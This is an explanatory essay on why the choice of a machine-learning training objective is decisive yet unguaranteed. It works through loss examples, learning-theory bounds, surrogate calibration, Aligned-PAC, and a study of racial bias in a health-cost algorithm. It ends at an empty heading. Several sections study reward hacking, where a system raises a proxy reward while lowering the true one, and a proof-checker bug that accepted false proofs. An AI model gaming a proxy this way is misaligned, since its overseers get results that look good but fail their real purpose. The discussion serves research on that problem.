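# The choice of training objective in machine learning, and why nothing guarantees it

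## What a training objective is, and what is claimed about it

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems from examples instead of hand-written rules. A designer picks a training objective, which is a quantity that measures how badly or how well a system does on a body of data, and a training procedure adjusts the system in many small steps to lower or raise it. The objective consists of a loss, which measures how bad an output is, or a reward, which measures how good it is, together with the data on which the procedure computes it. Spam filters, chatbots and driving software are all built this way, each with its own objective.

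Someone has to choose the objective before training begins, and so before anyone has seen the resulting system. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, describe this as the first step of the standard approach, in which designers define mathematically what the algorithm should do and then search for the solution that does it best. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, calls the choice of loss "absolutely central" to building effective models. A stronger claim is that the choice largely determines what the finished system does, and that no theorem or routine test can assure designers that they chose well.

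### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model is a function that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, while a large neural network has billions. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, uses the example of a particle detector. The input is a list of sensor readings, and the output is a number that should be near 0 for an electron and near 1 for a proton. Training is the search for parameters that produce these outputs.

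The loss makes "near" exact. Under squared loss, an output of 0.3 for a proton costs (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, while an output of 0.9 costs only 0.01. The data distribution describes how often each kind of example turns up. Designers almost never know it and work from a finite sample, so in practice they lower the average loss on the sample and hope that the average over the whole distribution follows. The general form is short:

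> Choose the parameters θ that minimize the average of L(θ, x), for examples x drawn from a distribution D.

Gradient descent is the usual way to search for parameters that minimize the average loss. For each parameter, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The procedure then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of these steps.

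### One set of deliveries, three forecasts

Suppose a courier firm wants to quote a single delivery time, and its last five deliveries took 10, 10, 12, 14 and 54 minutes. The model has one parameter, the forecast f.

With squared error as the loss, the slope of the average loss at a forecast f is 2(f − 20), where 20 is the mean of the five times. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the forecast from 0 to 4, then 7.2, then 9.76, and continues toward 20.

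Average absolute error is lowest at a different forecast, the median of 12 minutes. Raising the forecast by a minute adds a minute of error for every delivery that was faster than the forecast and removes a minute for every one that was slower, so the average stops falling when as many deliveries are below the forecast as above it.

If the firm minds lateness more than earliness, it could penalize each minute a delivery runs past the forecast by 0.9 and each minute it comes in early by 0.1. This is the quantile or pinball loss, which *Dim but not entirely dark* (2021), an astrophysics paper, writes as (y − f)(τ − 1[y < f]), where y is the observed value, f is the forecast, τ is the chosen quantile, here 0.9, and the bracket equals 1 when y is below f and 0 otherwise. Raising the forecast by a minute from 14 adds at most 0.1 to the loss on each of the four quicker deliveries and removes 0.9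 from the loss on the slow one, so the total loss keeps falling until the forecast reaches 54. With only five deliveries, the 90th percentile is the slowest of them.

| Average loss | Forecast 12 | Forecast 20 | Forecast 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 355.2 | **291.2** | 1,447.2 |
| Absolute error | **9.6** | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| Pinball loss, 90th percentile | 8.0 | 6.8 | **3.4** |

The data, the model and the arithmetic of averaging are the same in every row. A firm that budgets drivers' hours needs 20, because five deliveries at 20 minutes add up to the true total of 100. A customer who wants to know the typical wait is better served by 12, and a laboratory waiting for a perishable sample may want 54. The five numbers don't determine which of these purposes the firm serves. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, concludes more generally that asking forecasters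 for "some" forecast and scoring it with "some" measure is not a meaningful exercise. Either the forecaster must know the loss in advance, or the person asking must name the feature wanted, such as the mean or a quantile, and score the forecast with a loss that suits that feature.

### How language-model training fills in the form

Large language models pass through several stages of training, and each stage puts something different in the places of L and D.

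Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, usually uses next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The examples are long stretches of text, and at each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the examples.

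Supervised fine-tuning keeps that loss but trains on examples of instructions with good responses. Designers usually leave the user's prompt out of the loss calculation so that the model learns to produce responses rather than queries (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A base model, which has had only pretraining, may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, but after fine-tuning it answers "Paris".

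In preference-based fine-tuning, the model writes whole responses to a set of prompts, and a reward model trained on people's comparisons between responses scores them. Training raises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase the score. The negative of the whole expression is a loss, which training lowers.

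Reinforcement learning with checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program. In Lambert's example, the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, and a response earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs tests. Designers still have to choose how to turn the test results into a reward. Some give a reward only when every test passes, while others give credit in proportion to the number passed.

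Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, fit pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning into the same general form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organize their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around a difference that this form hides. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning compute the loss on text from other sources, whereas reinforcement learning computes it on text the model has just produced, so the training text changes as the model does.

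A finished system has usually been trained on several objectives in turn. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that progress after pretraining depends increasingly on how such stages fit together and less on any single dominant objective. Choosing the objective for a modern chatbot therefore means choosing several objectives and their order.

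### What the objective is easily confused with

The purpose of a system is what its designers want it to do, whether or not anyone can write it down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use driving as their example. The purpose is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to express that in full as a loss, so designers may train a network to imitate human drivers instead. Imitation is then a proxy, a measurable quantity optimized in place of the purpose. Suppose hazards make up one moment in 100,000. A network that does worse by a full unit of loss in every hazard adds only 0.00001 to its average loss. If it also lowers that average by 0.0001, roughly ten times as much, by better predicting where people drive within a wide lane, it gets a better score despite being more dangerous.

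An evaluation metric is a measure people apply to the trained system, and it often differs from the loss. For example, someone sorting particles may care about the share of mistakes. Gradient descent has no useful slope to follow on that measure because it does not change smoothly with the parameters, so designers train on a smoother loss. In *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe the usual practice as reducing one cost "in the hope that doing so will improve" another measure.

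Data are only part of the objective. The courier's five numbers were used with three objectives, and next-token loss gives two quite different objectives depending on whether the text is a web crawl or a set of model answers. The proportions in the data matter too. Duarte and colleagues warn that the outputs of a detector trained on equal numbers of two classes reflect that balance. If such a detector gives an event a 90 percent chance of being the rare kind, and only one in a hundred real events is of that kind, the correct figure by Bayes' theorem is about 8 percent.

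The architecture determines which functions the model can represent. The courier's one-number model gives the same prediction for a rainy Friday and a quiet Monday, whatever the loss. The optimizer is the search procedure, including the learning rate and the stopping rule. Penalties such as the drift term in preference-based fine-tuning belong to the objective, even though they look like optimizer settings, because training minimizes them as part of the same sum.

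### The argument in four premises

1. Training pushes a system toward whatever lowers its loss.
2. A different objective therefore tends to give a different system.
3. Theory and testing assure success only relative to the objective.
4. Whether the objective serves the purpose must be judged without that assurance.

According to the premises, the choice of training objective is decisive (1 and 2) and is also the least guaranteed part of the design (3 and 4).

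Gradient descent makes premise 1 true almost by construction, but it lowers the average loss only on a sample. Thomas and colleagues show how much that can matter in 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They ran a standard learning algorithm with a reward that penalized dangerously low blood sugar, and it often returned treatment policies that made low blood sugar more common. Those policies also did worse than the original treatment on the reward itself, so the failure came from searching with limited data rather than from choosing the wrong objective.

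Premise 2 includes the word "tends" because different losses sometimes have the same solution. If the deliveries had taken 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 minutes, squared error and absolute error would both have given 12. Some losses agree whatever the data. When the label is 0 or 1, squared error and cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss common in classification, have the same ideal solution, which is the true probability of a 1. Gneiting describes a family of losses whose best forecast is always the mean. This agreement holds for an ideal learner, but real learners have limited capacity and data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes in its formal model that changing the loss also changes how much effort is worth spending on learning fine distinctions. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a consequence for an engineer training a model to find pneumonia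 in X-rays. Weighting the loss by how bad each kind of mistake is gives the right incentive for choosing a diagnosis, but it can weaken the incentive to learn from the images, and the outcome can be worse even when judged by those same weights.

The theoretical case for premise 3 is that the standard guarantees connect performance on a sample to performance on new examples under the same loss and distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that such a guarantee does not establish that a low loss achieves the task's true objective. Testing has the same limit, as Gneiting shows with a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician who knows the process behind the prices always gives the true expected value, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. On squared error the statistician wins with 5.07, against 22.73 for the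 optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. On absolute error the pessimist wins with 0.96, against the statistician's 0.97, and on error relative to the forecast the optimist wins. The test was large and the arithmetic correct, but the statistician gave means, and absolute error rewards medians. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gives the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than all three.

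Thomas and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their algorithms let a user define an undesirable behaviour and keep the probability of producing it below a chosen limit. They tested the method on records of 43,303 university students, for whom standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Their method kept the expected errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent probability. This assurance concerns something other than average error, but it covers only behaviours the user defines, and Thomas and colleagues say they do not address undesirable behaviours the user never considered.

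The best reply to premise 4 is the statistical argument that a designer can learn from the data which loss to use. Berzal shows that minimizing squared error finds the most likely model if the noise in the data follows a bell curve, and that minimizing absolute error does the same if the noise follows a more sharply peaked distribution with heavier tails. A designer can learn something about the noise from the data, but the courier's purpose is to avoid being late, which requires a high quantile whatever shape the noise has. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, in defining a loss "we're free to invent whatever we think is useful for our task".

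Other design choices are easier to settle. For example, a designer can choose between two architectures by training both and keeping the one with the lower loss on fresh data. This method cannot settle the choice between two losses. The courier's squared-error forecast has an average loss of 291.2 squared minutes and the absolute-error forecast has an average loss of 9.6 minutes, but neither figure shows which forecast to quote. Comparing the forecasts requires some other measure, which someone also has to choose.

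A choice can be "decisive" without being "least guaranteed", and vice versa. No theorem recommends either squared or absolute error, but for the evenly spread deliveries, the choice between them makes no difference. In mathematics, by contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the criterion and the desired outcome coincide when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker gives the reward. The objective is as decisive there as anywhere, but the doubt in premise 4 nearly disappears.

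People also argue that an objective was the right choice because the system turned out well. None of the four premises implies this. If the courier quotes 12 minutes and complaints fall, the firm learns that 12 works for its customers, but not that it had good grounds for choosing the median beforehand, or that 20 would have done worse, since it never quoted 20.

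## What learning theory guarantees once the objective is fixed

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a system that performs well on examples it has seen will also perform well on new ones. Its standard theorems take the loss and the data distribution as given, which is the main evidence for premise 3. Other theorems, which bear on premise 4, connect one objective to another. They remove most of the doubt about an objective in a few settings and show that the doubt is very hard to remove in others.

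### The bound for a finite set of functions

Let H be the set of functions that a training procedure can choose from, and |H| the number of them. The procedure sees n examples, drawn independently from a distribution D, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. A function's training loss is its average loss on the n examples, and its true loss is its average over the whole of D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ, for every function in H, by at most

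> √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose 100 bits are enough to describe any function in the set, so |H| is 2^100, and let n be 10,000 and δ be 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 69.3, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7, and the bound is √(73.0/20,000), or about 0.06. With 95 percent confidence, a classifier that gets 3 percent of its training examples wrong will get at most about 9 percent of new examples wrong.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the bound in two steps. For a single function, fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that training loss and true loss differ by more than t to 2e^(−2nt²). But training selects a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all |H| functions at once. The probability that the losses differ by more than t for at least one function is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities,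 which is at most 2|H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. The bound is 0.014 for one function and 0.06 for 2^100 functions, because it depends on their number only through its logarithm.

Testing on held-out data rests on the same theorem. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats validation as learning with a smaller set of functions, the finished models the designer is comparing. With 20 models and 10,000 fresh examples, the bound is about 0.018.

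The formula contains neither the loss nor the distribution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the result for every distribution, and the proof works for any loss with a limited range, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one objective over another. If an engineer trains a spam filter on 10,000 messages whose labels have all been swapped by mistake, the bound is still 0.06, and a filter with a low training loss will reliably send real mail to the spam folder. The distribution matters just as much. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a cow detector that does well on photographs of cows in grassy fields because it relies on the grass, and so misses a cow standing on sand. The detector's guarantee was still correct, because it covered only more photographs of the same kind as the training set.

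For large networks, the bound is too weak to be useful even when its assumptions hold. A model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions. With 10,000 examples, the bound is above 700, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.06 would take about 1.5 trillion independent examples.

Zhao describes several refinements. One counts only the different ways the functions can label a sample, but for simple networks it still requires at least roughly as many examples as parameters. Researchers have also found that deep networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so a network's size cannot explain why it does well on new data. More recent bounds measure how far training has moved the model from a reference point fixed in advance, and they have given informative figures for small image classifiers. All these results concern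 the gap between training loss and true loss under one objective. Better bounds would strengthen the assurance in premise 3 but would not extend it to the purpose.

### Where a proof connects two objectives

Designers of classifiers often care about the error rate but minimize a smoother loss, called a surrogate, hoping that the error rate will fall with it. They do this partly because the error rate has no useful slope to follow, as described above, and partly because finding the function with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for many sets of functions. For two-class problems, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) proved a theorem about when this hope is justified, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*.

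Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model outputs a number f(x) and predicts its sign, so the product m = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. A surrogate is a function φ(m). The excess error is the amount by which the model's error rate is above the lowest rate any function could reach, and the excess surrogate loss has the same meaning for φ. For every f and every distribution,

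> ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where ψ is a function that one can calculate from φ. The table gives ψ for three common surrogates, with the largest excess error that remains possible when the excess surrogate loss is 0.02.

| Surrogate | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 0.02 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |

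In each case the excess error goes to zero as the excess surrogate loss does. This holds exactly when the surrogate is "classification-calibrated". That means that whenever one label is more likely than the other, a model forced to predict the less likely one has a higher expected loss. A convex surrogate φ (one whose curve never rises above a line segment joining two of its points) is classification-calibrated exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative.

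A surrogate can be convex and fall steadily as the margin grows, yet still fail the test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above it, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. If an input's label is +1 with probability 0.6, the output with the lowest expected loss is 0. It is also 0 if the probability is 0.4. An ideal learner with unlimited data would therefore give both inputs the same output, which would not show which label is more likely.

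The theorem requires both averages to be over the same distribution. It compares the model with the best of all possible functions, so a model too limited to approach the lowest surrogate loss keeps some excess error. It also takes the target as a given formula, here the error rate, which counts a job offer lost in the spam folder and an advertisement left in the inbox as one mistake each. The theorem connects the hinge loss to the error rate, but whoever runs the mail service still has to decide whether the error rate is what they care about.

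Proof checkers narrow the gap in a different way, because the reward itself tests for the desired result. In Lean, for example, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's remark that criterion and outcome coincide in mathematics assumes a sound checker, meaning one that accepts only valid proofs. This assumption can fail. Lean (2026) issued a release in July 2026 to fix a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one.

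The other assumption is that someone has stated the theorem correctly. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the kernel makes it certain that a proof establishes the formal statement, but gives no assurance that the statement matches the problem people had in mind. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a false claim about differences can therefore be true. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a verified proof of a flawed statement "mathematically meaningless". Still, the designer's job is now much smaller, because a mathematician can often judge a statement of a few lines even when its proof runs to thousands.

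### When one reward can stand in for another

Most purposes have no checker, so designers optimize a measure that usually correlates with what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it. First, selecting the highest scores also selects for measurement errors that raise scores. Second, a relationship between the measure and the goal that holds in ordinary cases can break down at the extremes. Third, if the two are correlated only because they share a cause, raising the measure may do nothing for the goal. Fourth, people who know the measure can game it.

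In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy for the true reward is immune to hacking. They studied reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function gives each policy an expected total. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

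"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher on the proxy and strictly lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that counts clean rooms is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

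This kind of safety is easily lost. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing has an average proxy reward of 0.1 and an average true reward of 0.1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

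Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the available policies include all the random ones, two reward functions are safe substitutes only when they rank every policy identically or when one of them is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If behaviour can change slightly in any direction, then for any other pair of reward functions, some small change will increase one expected reward and decrease the other. This remains true if policies with a low proxy reward are ruled out or if policies must be nearly deterministic, because small changes in every direction are still possible. A language model chooses its tokens at random from a probability distribution, so the case with random policies is the more relevant one for it.

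The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. Every true reward function then has a safe substitute that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But this only establishes that a substitute exists, and a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot check whether the chosen proxy is one.

The theorems cover finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy with a low proxy reward would do enormous good, even though training is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change. Hackable proxies do not always lead to hacking. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues judged that designers had usually avoided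 it by taking some care, though measurements on learned reward models show true quality falling under heavy optimization. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy separately before release.

A weaker standard allows more positive results. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means getting less true reward than the base policy. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that this definition allows guarantees for policies that training keeps close to the base policy. The penalty in preference-based fine-tuning is also meant to keep them close. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a theorem that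 rules out hacking in this sense for rewards corrected by its method. Such results guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the base policy, but they depend on a correlation that can't be estimated without information about the true reward.

### What unlabelled data leave undetermined

In supervised learning, the labels at least tie the loss to a task that someone has specified. Unsupervised learning has no labels, and designers often hope that a model trained to reproduce or predict the data will also discover its underlying structure. A guarantee about predicting the data does not by itself guarantee anything else, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has contrasted supervised and unsupervised learning on this point.

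Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved an impossibility result about learning such representations from images alone. Suppose a few hidden factors, such as an object's size and colour, generate each image. A model converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. The representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of those numbers. The theorem shows that if there are at least two factors and they are statistically independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that each new factor depends on all the old ones while the distribution of images stays exactly the same. A learner that sees only the images therefore can't tell the original factors from the mixed ones.

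For example, suppose two factors, a and b, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Then u and v are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Any process that generates images from a and b can be rewritten as one that generates them from u and v. A representation that separates a from b mixes u with v, and the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other. The follow-up paper *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

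In this failure, unlike the ones above, the learner can reach the lowest possible loss on the right distribution and still not have what the designer wanted, because two models with different internal structure reach the same loss. The task may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets, while real data may have structure that favours one solution, and a designer can add assumptions to the model that exploit it. Grouped examples, the order of frames in a video or a few labels could also help to identify the intended solution. The theorem does not affect uses of a model where people need only its predictions.

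Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time did have this problem. They trained more than 12,000 models with six objectives on seven data sets, and scored each model on six measures of disentanglement, which required access to the true factors. The choice of objective explained on average 37 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the strength of the objective's penalty raised this to 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. More important for premise 4, none of the scores they could calculate without labels reliably identified the good models, so a designer who had trained a good model would have had trouble recognizing it.

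### Aligned-PAC: a collection of requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to extend guarantees to part of the gap between objective and purpose. In their framework, Aligned-PAC, they study whether success on some requirements extends to others, as standard theory does for examples. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the usual term for guarantees like the bound above, which hold with high probability and up to a small error.

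The driving example above, in which hazards make up one moment in 100,000, shows why a single average is not enough. Lowering the probability of the safe response in a hazard from 0.99 to 0.5 raises the log loss for that moment by about 0.68, but raises the average by only about 0.000007. A network that also lowers its loss on ordinary roads by 0.001 has a better average, even though it may hit every second obstacle.

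More driving data of the same kind would not change these proportions. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observed that models trained on petabytes of driving data were still unreliable in rare situations. For example, a stop sign may be tilted or partly hidden, or it may be printed on a shirt, where the car should ignore it.

In Aligned-PAC, each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ, the highest average loss that counts as acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this triple a proxy. There is also a distribution T over requirements, and the goal is to find a model h that minimizes

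> the probability, for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T, that the average of ℓ(h, x) over D is greater than τ.

Suppose T gives equal weight to two driving requirements. One limits imitation loss on ordinary roads to 2.01, and the other limits the probability of an unsafe response, measured only in hazards, to 0.05. The network that imitates better has an imitation loss of 2.000 but fails half of all hazards, so it violates one of the two requirements and scores 0.5. Another has an imitation loss of 2.001 and fails 1 percent of hazards, so it meets both requirements and scores 0. Once a model meets a threshold, improving further on that requirement doesn't change its score, and success on easy roads can no longer offset failure in hazards. The weight of the hazard requirement also no longer depends on how rare hazards are.

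Designers train on some requirements and hold others back, just as they hold back examples in ordinary testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother score, which is the square of the amount by which a loss exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over all of T minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means that performance on the training requirements overstates performance on T as a whole. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also low, since a model that fails every requirement equally has no gap.

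Theorem 1 gives the amount of testing needed to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for a model fixed before the test begins. The tester draws

> N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up,

and tests the same number of draws from the training requirements, again with new examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, and 70,120 examples altogether.

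With 3,506 draws, chance variation between requirements moves each of the two averages by at most about 0.025. Using only 10 examples per requirement adds at most another 0.025, because squaring turns random fluctuations around a threshold into apparent violations. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and their difference is within 0.1. This is a coarse guarantee, since a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator reduces the growth in examples from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. The number of fresh requirements grows as 1/ε² with either estimator.

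A simple pass-or-fail test needs far less data. It draws 60 requirements, checks the model on 35 examples for each (2,100 in total), and accepts the model only if it meets every threshold. By the paper's Theorem 4, a model that misses more than 10 percent of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. However, a good model may also fail, because if its true loss is exactly at a threshold, its measured loss can exceed that threshold by chance.

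They also offer a training method, proxy-boosting. It trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, raises the weight of those the model does badly on, trains another, and repeats. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it runs. Theorem 5 guarantees that this system meets every training requirement on average if some single model can meet almost all requirements by a margin, and if ordinary training comes close to the best available model for every weighting that arises. With 100 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, following the theorem literally requires 24,355 rounds, each of which trains a model. The guarantee covers only the average over these models, so some may individually violate a requirement.

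Aligned-PAC somewhat weakens premise 4. A designer with a large, independently drawn sample of requirements can get a statistical assurance about requirements not used in training, which no test under a single loss provides.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's validation theorems apply to a finished model. No general result yet establishes how many training requirements a learner needs before it will do well on new ones. If designers use the test results to choose between models or to improve one, they need fresh requirements for the next test. The theorems also don't give the amount of data and computation that the training step in proxy-boosting would take.

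The largest open question is where the requirements come from. All the guarantees are relative to T, and someone has to decide what T contains and how much weight each requirement gets. If nobody writes a requirement about cyclists, none of the 3,506 fresh draws will include one, and a driving system can pass the test without ever having encountered a cyclist. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements would satisfy the formula for N but add almost nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour and look for missing ones by studying the failures of candidate models. They add that the generator and the learner might share blind spots, in which case the held-out requirements would miss the same things as the training ones.

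## Evidence that the objective shapes what a system does

Premises 1 and 2 are the empirical claims that training pushes a system toward whatever lowers its loss and that a different objective tends to produce a different system. The most direct test is to change the objective, keep the model, inputs and training procedure the same, and compare the results. Researchers can do this with small systems, but pretraining a large language model twice is very expensive, so for large models they more often work out which mistakes an objective should cause and then look for them.

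### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with unusually good access to its inputs, objective and predictions, and to the patients' later health records.

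The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs but not race. The hospital in the study treated this prediction as a measure of health needs. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

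The algorithm predicted its target, cost, well. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor comparing scores with costs would have found almost no difference between the groups.

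Illness, however, differed by race among patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, discrimination, and reduced trust in the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference in spending, so more claims data or a better learning algorithm would not have closed the gap in illness.

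They then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. They used two-thirds of the data for training, again without race, and the remaining third for testing. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

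| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each model captures more of its own target than the other two do, as premise 1 predicts. These differences, shown in the first three columns, are only a few percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first model and the third. How much the choice of objective matters therefore depends on which property of the system is measured.

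The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a target that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The paper's abstract also reports a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients who would receive extra help. That result comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill.

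Unequal health care and the choice of target both affected which patients the models selected, and the designers controlled the choice of target. That choice had such a large effect because hospitals spent different amounts on equally sick Black and White patients. If spending had been equal, predicting cost and predicting illness would have selected more similar groups. But the inequality was present in the data for all three models, and only the target differed between them.

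The new target is also a proxy. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are.

The case also illustrates premise 3, because routine testing used the same proxy as training. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. Doctors corrected little of the problem afterwards. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those they enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 percent.

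### Ciphers and the probability of the answer

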